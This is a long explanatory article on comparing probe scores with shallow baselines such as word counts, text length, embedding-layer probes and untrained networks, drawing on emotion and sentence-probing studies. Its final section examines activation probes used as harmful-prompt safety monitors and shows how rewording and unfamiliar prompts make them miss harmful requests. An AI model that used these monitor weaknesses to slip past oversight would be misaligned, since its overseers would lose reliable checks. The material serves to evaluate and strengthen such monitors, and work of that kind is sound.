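# Shallow baselines for judging probe accuracy: word counts, text length, input embeddings and untrained networks

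## What a probe score means, and four cheap points of comparison

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train to predict a label from a neural network's internal activations, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The label might be whether a sentence is grammatical, which emotion its writer felt, or where a named city lies. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named these classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

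Probes have since become a standard tool for arguing that a network represents something. If a probe predicts the label on texts outside its training data, the activations must carry information about that label, but the result doesn't show where the information came from. A language model computes its activations from a text, and much of what people probe for is partly visible in the text itself. An angry message, for example, tends to contain angry words. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and what to compare it with.

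One way to interpret a probe's accuracy is to compare it with that of a shallow baseline, a predictor that uses only surface features of the text or only features from an untrained network. Researchers score the baseline on the same labels and the same data split as the probe.

### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding layer, or layer 0. Each later layer computes a new vector, the hidden state, at every token position. A mechanism called attention lets the state at one position draw on the states at all earlier positions but not later ones (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*). Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 28 layers above its embedding layer, so each token has 29 vectors of 3,072 numbers each.

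Pooling reduces a text's token vectors to one, because texts differ in length and a probe needs an input of fixed size. The simplest rule keeps only the last token's state, which can contain information from the whole text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies its grammaticality probe to the last token, usually a punctuation mark. Mean pooling averages the states of all tokens, and max pooling keeps the highest score among the tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares max pooling with the other two.

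The choice of pooling rule affects results, though usually not by much. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts in three models. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for last-token pooling, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The gap was wider on concepts of medium difficulty, between 0.042 and 0.113.

### Training the probe and scoring it

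Most probes are logistic regressions. For a yes-or-no label and a pooled hidden state h, the probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight per dimension of h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Training picks the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + α‖w‖².

The first term grows when the probe gives the correct label yᵢ a low probability. The second keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for a probe with thousands of weights to memorise a few thousand examples. With more than two classes, each class c gets its own weights, and its probability is exp(w_c·h + b_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The probe is kept linear so that it can only compute weighted sums, and the network must already have done most of the computation needed to tell the classes apart.

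Researchers then score the probe on held-out items, which they have to choose carefully. Laubrock's corpora, for example, pair human texts with AI-written ones on the same topic, so all texts derived from the same human original stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise, a probe could score higher by recognising the topic.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest score to read, but it can mislead because it depends on the decision threshold and on how common each class is. For example, one of Laubrock's corpora contains 61 human chat messages and 239 AI ones, so a rule that labels every message "AI" would be 79.7% accurate.

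AUROC avoids this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It equals the fraction of all positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with each tie counted as ½. The rule that always answers "AI" gives every item the same score, so every pair is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5, or chance.

For continuous labels such as latitude the usual score is R², the share of the label's variance that the probe accounts for:

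R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

Here ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the mean of the labels. Predicting the mean every time gives 0, and perfect prediction gives 1.

### Why chance is a weak comparison

Many papers compare a probe's accuracy with chance or with always guessing the majority class, neither of which uses the text. Beating these baselines shows that the activations carry some information about the label, but any clue in the wording is enough to produce that result. The comparison makes sense only if we assume that the text contains no such clues.

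Surface features of a text often reveal a lot about its label. These are properties that one can read from the text without interpreting it, such as word counts, length or punctuation. A surface feature that happens to predict the label in a particular dataset is a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use "shortcut" for the decision rule that rests on such a feature, which does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

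An early set of probing tasks shows that chance can be a misleading baseline. One task in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) is to predict whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or present tense. The data are balanced, so always guessing the majority class scores 50.0%. A classifier on word counts scores 77.7%. No main-verb form in the test set occurs in the training set, but the other verbs in a sentence tend to share the main verb's tense, and the classifier can use those.

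As a control, some studies shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. When Laubrock did this, the probes' AUROC fell to 0.50. This rules out memorisation but not shortcuts, because shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and the wording. Word counts did at least as well as the probes on Laubrock's task of telling human-written from AI-written German. On the short chat messages, the probes' median sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.83, while a classifier on word frequencies reached about 0.89 and a probe on the averaged input embeddings about 0.85.

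### Four baselines

**Bag-of-words classifiers.** These use only how often each word or short word sequence occurs in a text. Most use TF-IDF, which scales down the counts of words that occur in many texts, so that "the" counts for little and "furious" for a lot. A logistic regression then gives each word a weight. With single words alone, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are identical. Adding word pairs captures some word order, but the classifier still misses sarcasm and long-range negation. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF reached an AUROC of 0.83 on sentiment, against 0.97 for a method that reads activations, a gap the paper attributes to phrases like "not bad". A bag-of-words classifier also starts with no knowledge of the language. It treats "furious" and "livid" as unrelated until labelled examples link each to anger, so it needs many labels to perform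 well. On toxicity, the same paper's TF-IDF classifier rose from 0.836 with 500 labels to 0.904 with about 5,000. The classifier's simplicity also makes it a useful check on a benchmark. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, argues that if such a low-capacity model already saturates a benchmark, nobody can attribute high scores on it to sophisticated inference.

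A **length-only classifier** takes one number as input, the length of the text in characters, words, tokens or steps. It is useless on data carefully balanced for length, but balancing takes work. Laubrock had to cut every chat message to its first 25 words because human and AI messages differed considerably in length, and Agarwal allowed paired passages to differ by at most 25 tokens. A probe can pick up length even when averaging seems to have removed it. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016) reports classifiers that predicted sentence length from averaged word vectors alone, with 45% to 65% accuracy against a 20% baseline. This is possible because an average over many words tends to lie closer to the overall mean than an average over few.

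**An embedding-layer probe** is the same probe applied at layer 0. It has access to more than each token's identity, because training tends to give related words similar vectors, so "furious" and "livid" can start out close together. It has no access to context, so "cold" has the same vector whether the text is about a drink or a reply. Pooling matters more here than anywhere else. The mean over all token embeddings is in effect a bag of words with some vocabulary knowledge built in, while the last token's embedding carries information about that token only. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) probed the model Pythia-2.8B on names of places and historical figures. Of these names, 97% spanned more than one token, so a last-token reading at layer 0 covered only the final fragment of each, which makes it a very weak baseline.

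**Untrained networks.** Here the probe reads a network of the same architecture with random weights, either throughout or only above a trained embedding layer. The probe has access to the whole text, in order, and to all the mixing that the architecture performs, but to nothing that the randomised layers would have learned in training. Such a network can still help a probe, because random layers keep information about their input and recombine it in many arbitrary ways, and a trained probe can pick out the useful combinations. Alain and Bengio found that, on images of handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. If a probe on the trained network beats one on a wholly random network, the trained word vectors alone may explain the lead. Using trained embeddings in the baseline too rules out that explanation.

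The four baselines overlap, so their scores cannot be added together. Researchers commonly compare the probe with the strongest one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the majority class and a classifier on the prompt text.

### A ten-way emotion probe

For example, in *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) passed 4,000 short descriptions of situations through Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 400 for each of ten emotions such as afraid, furious, lonely and grateful. They averaged the hidden states over tokens, trained a ten-way logistic regression at each of the 29 levels on 80% of the texts, and chose layer 11 by cross-validation within that 80%. They tested both the probe and its baselines on the remaining 800 texts.

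| Predictor | Accuracy (%) | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 | 0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 | 0.6 |
| Embedding-layer probe | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 54.6 | 44.6 |
| Layer-11 probe | 63.6 | 53.6 |

The probe's accuracy is more than six times chance and 53.6 points above it. A baseline that uses only word counts scores 44.6 points above chance, which is 83% of the probe's gain. The margin, meaning the probe's score minus the baseline's score on the same test items, is 9.0 points, or about 72 texts out of 800.

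The probe and TF-IDF may well be right about different texts, so this does not show that the probe works by counting words. The probe still scored 58.7% with a quarter of the training data, so its lead over TF-IDF is not just due to TF-IDF having too few labels to learn from. The embedding-layer probe has the model's own word vectors, including whatever they hold about related words, but it does no better than TF-IDF. The last nine points therefore depend on the layers above the embedding table.

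The probe could be detecting feelings that the text implies but doesn't name, as in a description labeled "angry" that reads "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball". It could also be using a little word order plus the kind of mixing that random layers do without training. Bollepally and colleagues don't report results for an untrained network or a length-only classifier, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

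Results also vary widely around the average. In tests on pairs of emotions, where chance is 50%, the hidden states separated furious from grateful with 98.0% accuracy, against 87.5% for TF-IDF, and devastated from sad with 75.5%, against 66.7%. For afraid and terrified, TF-IDF was more accurate, with 61.4% against 60.3%.

Whether nine points is a lot depends on the standard used. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a TF-IDF classifier by at least 10 points of accuracy, a threshold the emotion probe would just miss. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, decided in advance that a probe must beat the strongest baseline without hidden states by 0.05 AUROC. They also required a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero. Garg (2026), in *How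 High Is 0.6?*, accounts for how much room there was to improve by placing each score between a floor that simple inputs already reach and a ceiling that the full input allows.

Any probe result therefore raises two questions. The first is what it means to score below each baseline, since word counts, text length, layer 0 and a random network each point to a different simple explanation. The second is how far the probe must outscore these baselines to provide evidence that the trained network computes something beyond the surface of its text.

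## Ten sentence-probing tasks scored against every kind of baseline

Around 2018, much probing research concerned sentence encoders, networks that turn a whole sentence into a single vector. Conneau and colleagues built ten tasks to find out which properties of a sentence can be recovered from that vector, including the tense task that showed earlier why chance is a weak comparison. They scored length, word counts, averaged word vectors and untrained encoders as baselines on every task. Researchers still use the tasks. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), for example, uses them to compare the layers of large language models.

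### The tasks and the precautions in the data

The sentences come from a corpus of books and have 5 to 28 words each. Every task has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

Two tasks test surface properties of the sentence, namely its length (in six bins) and which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three test syntax, with the probe predicting whether two adjacent words have been swapped, the depth of the parse tree, or the sequence of phrases at the top of the tree. In the other five, which the paper groups as semantic, the probe predicts the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of its subject, the number of its object, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one, or whether two joined clauses are in their original order.

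Conneau and colleagues took several precautions against shortcuts. In the tense and number tasks, no target word form occurs in more than one split. Tree depth, the longest path from the root of the parse tree to any word, normally grows with sentence length, so they sampled sentences in a way that broke the correlation. One of their examples has 22 tokens but a depth of 5.

The odd-word-out task uses replacement words whose pairings with neighbouring words are about as common as those of the original words. One altered sentence ends "if it was real or a spoonful", with "spoonful" replacing "ploy". No replacement word appears in more than one split of the data.

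The word baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier on TF-IDF scores, which learns how typical each word is of each class and combines the evidence as if the words were independent. A second version adds word pairs. The averaged-vector baseline averages a sentence's fastText vectors, which are pre-trained word vectors of 300 numbers each, so it resembles a mean-pooled embedding-layer probe. The untrained encoders have random weights but receive the same fastText vectors as input. For most tasks, the probe on the vectors is a small neural network instead of a logistic regression.

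The encoder in the table below is a BiLSTM-max, which Conneau and colleagues trained to translate English into French on about two million sentences. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word and updates its state at each step. A BiLSTM runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards, and "max" means that the sentence vector keeps the highest value each dimension reaches at any word.

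| Task (accuracy, %) | Majority class | Length | Single words | Averaged vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Top phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Swapped neighbours | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
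| Tense | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Odd word out | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Clause order | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Some margins in this table are negative. On word content, the trained encoder scores 30.5 points below its untrained version, so training for translation made individual words harder for the probe to recover.

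### Tree depth and tense

The trained encoder beats the length-only classifier by almost the same margin on tree depth (33.6 points) as on tense (33.0), but its margins over the other baselines differ between the two tasks.

On tree depth, the length-only classifier does barely better than the majority class, so the precaution against length worked. But this also means that beating the length baseline shows little more than beating chance. The margin is 27.6 points over single words, since few words are typical of deep trees, but 14.6 over averaged vectors. Conneau and colleagues suspect that these vectors carry more abstract features, such as part of speech, which hint at sentence structure.

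The trained encoder beats the untrained encoder, which also has access to word order, by 5.5 points. Even without training, the encoder beats the majority class by 28.3 points, compared with 33.8 points after training. The 5.5-point difference is about 550 test sentences, too many to attribute to the choice of test items.

On tense, the trained encoder scores 11.8 points above single words, 0.4 above averaged vectors and 0.3 above the untrained encoder. The last two margins are about the size of the standard error, which is roughly 0.3 points for an accuracy near 89.5% on 10,000 sentences. The trained encoder's vectors contain tense, but so do the word vectors it started from, and the score is no evidence that learning to translate added anything.

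These small margins also depend on the probe. With logistic regression, the trained encoder scores 87.8% on tense, the same as averaged vectors and 0.9 points below the untrained encoder. Its lead over the untrained encoder on tree depth shrinks from 5.5 points to 2.6.

The tense task left some room for improvement over averaged vectors, despite errors in its labels. The labels come from an automatic parser, and when an author checked 200 test sentences, 85.0% of the labels were right. Averaged vectors already score above that, perhaps because a probe can learn the parser's regular mistakes. The best tense score of any encoder was 91.5%, from one trained to reproduce the same parser's trees.

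### Why word cues work even when the target words are new

In 95.2% of the test sentences for the tense task, the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence. Counting past and present forms, without identifying the main verb, would therefore nearly always give the right answer. Naive Bayes associates verbs such as "sensed", "lied" and "announced" most strongly with the past class, and "uses", "chuckles" and "frowns" most strongly with the present class.

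A probe scores 11.4 points higher with averaged word vectors than with single words because it can also use verbs that were not in its training data. The pre-trained vectors of past-tense verbs share features, so what the probe learns from some of these verbs carries over to others. Keeping the training and test vocabularies disjoint therefore stops a probe from relying on memorised words, but does much less to stop it from relying on word vectors.

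Counting is less reliable for grammatical number. The subject's number matches that of most nouns in the sentence 75.9% of the time, and the object's does 78.7% of the time. Averaged vectors score 82.1% on subjects, somewhat more than a majority count would give, so they probably pick up other cues, such as "is" and "are". The trained encoder still beats averaged vectors by 8.2 points for subjects and 9.3 for objects. We would expect this lead if the encoder has learned something about which noun is the subject and that knowledge helps only where counting fails.

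A later experiment removed word order from the training text itself. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) compares versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. A version trained on normal sentences scored 87.83% on the tense task, and one trained on sentences with their words shuffled scored 87.88%. A third version, whose training text gave no information about which words occur together, scored 68.45%. Accuracy on tense therefore depended heavily on learning which words occur together and hardly at all on learning their order.

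More surprisingly, the shuffled version also did better on tree depth, scoring 40.24% against the normal version's 35.97%. These probes read only the final layer, so the normal version may encode more about depth in lower layers. Still, a good tree-depth score doesn't prove that a model learned syntax from word order. Word order did matter for detecting swapped neighbours, where the score fell from 81.82% to 58.37% with shuffling.

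### The odd word out

The odd-word-out task looks like the hardest of the ten to solve by shortcut. Sentence length and averaged word vectors score close to chance, and people reach 81.2%. But the untrained BiLSTM-max scores 73.3%, and it scores 73.2% after being trained to translate into French. Six of the seven training tasks that Conneau and colleagues tried gave scores between 73.2% and 73.6%. The seventh, judging whether one sentence follows from another, lowered the score to 62.1%.

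The word baseline's 38.0% is also odd, because it is well below the 50% expected by chance. The classifier has learned something, since reversing its answers would make it 62.0% accurate. The likely cause is the rule that no replacement recurs across splits, which was meant to stop classifiers from memorising words. A word used as an intruder in the test set appeared in training only where it belonged, so Naive Bayes probably learned to associate it with intact sentences. This also inflates the trained encoder's lead over the word baseline, which is 35.2 points, compared with 23.2 over chance.

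Conneau and colleagues found the untrained encoder's score puzzling. Random recurrent weights roughly record word position, but the substituted word can appear anywhere in the sentence, so position alone shouldn't help. They suggested that other biases of the architecture explained the score. Of the sentences that people had also judged, the encoder labelled 83% as altered, and its errors made no evident sense. About 52% of those sentences were altered, so the encoder was right on at most 69% of them, which is lower than its accuracy on the whole test set.

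*No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019), a study of random sentence encoders, offers a more mundane explanation. Software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. If max pooling includes this padding, any feature that is negative at every real word becomes zero. The vector then shows whether a sentence was padded, which depends on the other sentences in its batch.

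This can leak the label. SentEval, the toolkit for these tests, sorts sentences by length before batching them. In four sentiment, opinion and subjectivity datasets, Wieting and Kiela found that between 70% and 92% of the affected sentences belonged to the same class. Length did not correlate with class in one of these datasets, a set of product reviews, so a length-only baseline would have missed the problem. Accuracy dropped when they changed the sorting; for example, InferSent, a BiLSTM-max encoder from an earlier paper by Conneau and others, fell from 81.6% to 79.9% on one sentiment dataset.

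Wieting and Kiela didn't test for this leak on the odd-word-out task, so its role there is an inference, but several results are consistent with it. Their random LSTM, which also used max pooling, scored 49.7%, which is chance. Conneau and colleagues got 73.0%, and both studies used logistic regression, so the type of probe can't explain the difference. The 2018 encoders that kept the last state instead of the maximum scored between 49.6% and 55.6%. However, the two studies used different word vectors and encoder sizes, so these results don't confirm that the leak caused the difference.

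The random LSTM's 73.3% on the odd word out looks even stranger beside later results, because it would mean that an untrained network detects misplaced words better than the trained transformers in two later studies. *RuSentEval* (2021) reports between 56.1% and 62.3% on the English task for five multilingual transformers, with word-based baselines at about 50%. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (*What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, 2019) ran all ten tasks on BERT, an early transformer, and on a copy with random weights. BERT's last layer scored 65.2% on the odd word out, 15.3 points above the untrained copy, which was at chance.

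If padding is the cause, it may have affected other rows of the 2018 table. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 35.6% on tree depth, compared with 46.2% for the 2018 untrained encoder. On swapped neighbours, the scores were 55.2% and 70.6%. The trained encoders used the same pooling, so their scores could also be too high. The 5.5-point margin on tree depth might therefore be too small or too large.

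The tense result is more reliable. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 86.6%, and InferSent scored 86.8% with the padding corrected. SkipThought, another trained encoder, reached 90.2%, so training can add a few points on tense, but far fewer than a comparison with word counts would suggest.

### How the choice of baseline changes the margin

Conneau and colleagues also trained two other architectures on the same English–French translation task. BiLSTM-last keeps the final state of the recurrent network instead of the maximum. The gated ConvNet processes short windows of neighbouring words.

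| Translation-trained encoder | Tense: score | Tense: margin over untrained | Tense: margin over averaged vectors | Depth: score | Depth: margin over untrained | Depth: margin over averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-max | 89.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 51.7 | 5.5 | 14.6 |
| BiLSTM-last | 88.1 | 3.2 | −1.0 | 42.4 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Gated ConvNet | 87.9 | 9.7 | −1.2 | 44.6 | 14.3 | 7.5 |

On tense, the trained ConvNet scores 9.7 points higher than its untrained version but lower than a plain average of word vectors. The gain arises because the untrained ConvNet scrambles information in its input, and training only restores it. An untrained network is therefore not always a stricter baseline than averaged word vectors, even though it has access to more of the sentence.

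On tree depth, the trained encoders beat their untrained versions by 5.5 to 14.3 points and averaged vectors by 5.3 to 14.6. The margins narrow to 5.3 to 7.5 points when each encoder is compared with the stronger of its two baselines, which is a good reason to run both and report the smaller margin.

"Untrained" can also mean different things. BERT's last layer and the translation-trained BiLSTM-max both score 89.5% on tense, but Jawahar and colleagues report that BERT beats its untrained version by 27.7 points, while the BiLSTM-max beats its own by 0.3. Jawahar and colleagues randomised every weight, including the word vectors, so their margin also counts what BERT's embedding layer had learned. Some of the difference must have other causes, since they also used a different architecture and read only the vector of a special first token. But *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov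 and Hovy, 2020) also found that word vectors matter. In models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, pre-trained word embeddings, rather than the training task itself, played a considerable role in encoding the probed properties.

Vector size also affects the margin, because a longer vector gives the probe more weights to fit. Wieting and Kiela used a random matrix to expand each word vector from 300 numbers to 4,096, then pooled the results. This adds no information about word order, yet accuracy rose from 62.7% to 71.3% on the top-phrases task and from 83.7% to 86.3% on tense. They recommend that the baseline and the encoder use the same word vectors, classifier and number of dimensions.

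## Harmful-prompt probes against word-count classifiers

Probes can also serve as safety monitors, using a language model's activations to flag harmful requests. They take very little compute to run, and published ones often score close to 100%. But harmful requests tend to contain distinctive words, so a word-count classifier may do nearly as well. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that it did, and concluded that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. Several papers from 2026 repeat the comparison on other data and other labels, and the probes' margins over word counts range from below zero to more than 20 points.

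### Building the baseline

A bag-of-words classifier uses a vocabulary made up of the n-grams in its training texts. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words (a unigram is one word, a bigram two and a trigram three). Each text is represented as a list of counts, one per vocabulary entry, and nearly all of the counts are zero. The classifier ignores n-grams that occur only in the test texts, because they aren't in the vocabulary.

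Suppose there are four training prompts. Two are harmful ("how to make a bomb" and "how to steal a car") and two are benign ("name a red fruit" and "describe a fast car"). With single words only, the vocabulary has 12 entries. Wang and colleagues used Naive Bayes, like the word baseline in the sentence-probing tasks. It estimates how likely each word w is in each class c:

P(w | c) = (n(w, c) + 1) / (n(c) + V).

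Here n(w, c) is how often word w occurs in class c, n(c) is the number of words in the class, and V is the vocabulary size. Adding 1 prevents a probability of zero for words that never occur in a class. The harmful prompts have 10 words in total and the benign ones have 8. "How" occurs twice in the harmful prompts and never in the benign ones, so its probability is 3/22 in the harmful class and 1/20 in the benign class, and its presence multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7.

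Wang and colleagues give the example prompt "how to make a bread". "How" and "to" each multiply the odds of harm by 2.7, "make" by 1.8 and "a" by 0.9, while "bread" has no entry. The two classes are equally common, so the odds come to 12.3 to 1, or a 92% probability that the prompt is harmful. Replacing "bread" with "bomb" raises this only to 96%. In these four prompts, "how to" is a stronger sign of harm than any dangerous word.

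TF-IDF replaces the raw counts with weighted ones. A common version of the formula is

tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t))) + 1],

where tf(t, d) is how often the term t occurs in the text d, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is how many of them contain t. In "how to make a bomb", the word "a" gets a weight of 1 because all four prompts contain it. "How" gets 1.51 and "bomb" gets 1.92. Most implementations then divide each text's numbers by the length of its vector, so that long texts don't get larger values, which gives 0.28, 0.42 and 0.53.

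A logistic regression on these numbers uses the same formula as the probe, with the TF-IDF vector in place of the hidden state. In the example, "how" and "to" always occur together, so Naive Bayes counts the same evidence twice. Logistic regression fits all its weights jointly, so it would divide the weight between the two words.

A classifier can also count runs of characters (character n-grams), usually three to five long. A word classifier can't apply what it learned from "bomb" to "bombing", but the two words share the runs "bom", "omb" and "bomb". Character n-grams therefore handle word endings and misspellings better, though they also match "bomb" to unrelated words such as "bombastic".

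Small choices in how a classifier counts words can change which cues it can use. Wang and colleagues used plain counts of unigrams, bigrams and trigrams, and dropped any n-gram that occurred in only one training text. In the four-prompt example, that rule would drop "bomb" and keep "how", "to", "a" and "car".

### Near-perfect scores for both classifiers

Wang and colleagues paired one malicious dataset with one benign dataset at a time, took up to 500 prompts from each, and tested on 20% of them. The malicious prompts came from safety benchmarks such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and the benign ones from collections of everyday instructions (Alpaca and Dolly) or factual questions (SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions). The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier trained to separate the classes by the widest gap. Its input was the last token's state in the last layer of models from the Gemma,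 Llama and Qwen families.

The probes were more than 98% accurate on every combination. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%.

In this design, all the malicious prompts come from one source and all the benign prompts from another, so a probe can use any difference in style between the sources as a shortcut. AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, for example, differ in author, purpose and form, as well as in how dangerous the requests are.

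The probes did much worse on harmful prompts from new sources. When trained on Alpaca as the benign class and one of two malicious datasets, they detected between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench prompts and between 0.4% and 43.4% of AdvBench prompts. They still labelled 79% to 95% of Dolly's benign prompts correctly, so their main error was labelling unfamiliar harmful prompts as benign.

### Equal accuracy and equal features

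Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two classifiers use the same features. If a probe is right on 99% of the test prompts and Naive Bayes is right on 96%, they can disagree on at most 5%, or ten prompts in a test set of at most 200, whatever features each one uses. Finding out which features a classifier uses requires prompts for which the candidate features predict different labels.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in malicious prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these rewrites as malicious, so their accuracy was between 8% and 37%.

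The paper is inconsistent about which label is correct for the rewrites. In describing the set-up, it predicts that a classifier that understood harm would score lower on them, which makes sense only if "malicious" is correct. The later analysis counts "benign" as correct, and the other results fit that reading much better.

This experiment is the paper's strongest evidence for its conclusion. Something the rewriting preserved, probably the phrasing, was enough for the probes to label a prompt malicious. The experiment doesn't show that Naive Bayes relies on the same thing. The four-prompt classifier above makes the same mistake about bread, but Wang and colleagues report no Naive Bayes scores on the rewrites, so we can't tell whether the two methods fail on the same prompts.

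Next, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites to remove the original phrasing. Accuracy rose from 20.6–36.5% to 82.7–100%. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the probes depend on phrasing, but accuracy may have risen because the paraphrases were unfamiliar. The HarmBench results show that these probes tend to label unfamiliar prompts as benign, which is the correct answer for every paraphrase. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would help to separate the two explanations, because a probe that depended only on phrasing would miss them, while one that also used harmful content would still catch many.

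The last experiment used the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes also rely on trigger words. However, many of the prompts also use "how to" phrasing, which could account for the result on its own. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites, which had that phrasing without the dangerous words.

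These results don't show that the language models fail to represent harmfulness. Phrasing and harm predict the label equally well in the training data, so the probe can fit the labels using either one. Changing the classifier didn't help, as logistic regression and a small neural network also scored only about 23% to 30% on the rewrites. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the answers were 96.5% to 100% accurate, but they tested this only on the original prompts, where phrasing also predicts the answer.

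*The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which did score text classifiers on closely matched prompts, shows the importance of the training data more clearly. TF-IDF classifiers fell from an AUROC of at least 0.976 on broad data to between 0.535 and 0.567 on matched pairs. When the training data included matched pairs, text classifiers reached 0.865 to 0.955, and activations gave no clear improvement over them.

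### Alarming words in both classes

The full XSTest set also contains unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words as the safe ones. For example, "How can I kill a person?" is the counterpart of "How can I kill a Python process?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts to compare probes on four models with four text-only inputs. The prompts were split into eight groups, with each prompt type in the same group as its counterpart. The classifiers were trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth.

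Tsatsos also trained classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of unnecessary refusals. The classifiers had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful.

| Predictor (AUROC) | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 0.508 | – |
| Single words | 0.679 | – |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 | – |
| Runs of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 | 0.640 |
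| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 |

On XSTest, the probes beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, and they beat it in all eight groups for all four models. This is good evidence that a probe can use more than the presence of alarming words. Text length was useless on average, although its AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across the groups.

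The text classifiers were at a disadvantage, however, because they learned from at most 400 prompts, and many of the key words in the test group may never have appeared in the other seven groups. The language models had learned what such words mean before the probes were fitted. The margin therefore reflects knowledge of vocabulary as well as use of context. An embedding-layer probe could help separate the two, but Tsatsos left out the embedding layer.

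On OR-Bench the margins shrink to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, compared with 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. The OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation, so some of the errors could be in the labels.

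These results also suggest a less severe interpretation of the low scores that Wang and colleagues found on new datasets. A probe can miss most harmful prompts from a new source because its outputs have shifted, even if it still separates those prompts well from everyday requests. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but the same probes ranked toxic prompts above ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.944 to 0.998.

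### Predicting a safety classifier's mistakes

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, reply directly to Wang and colleagues, but their probe predicts a different label. They start with a safety classifier, a model that reads a user's prompt and an assistant's response and gives a verdict of safe or unsafe. The probe reads the classifier's hidden state and estimates the probability that the verdict is correct, as judged by a separate language model applying a written policy. If that probability falls below one half, their system reverses the verdict.

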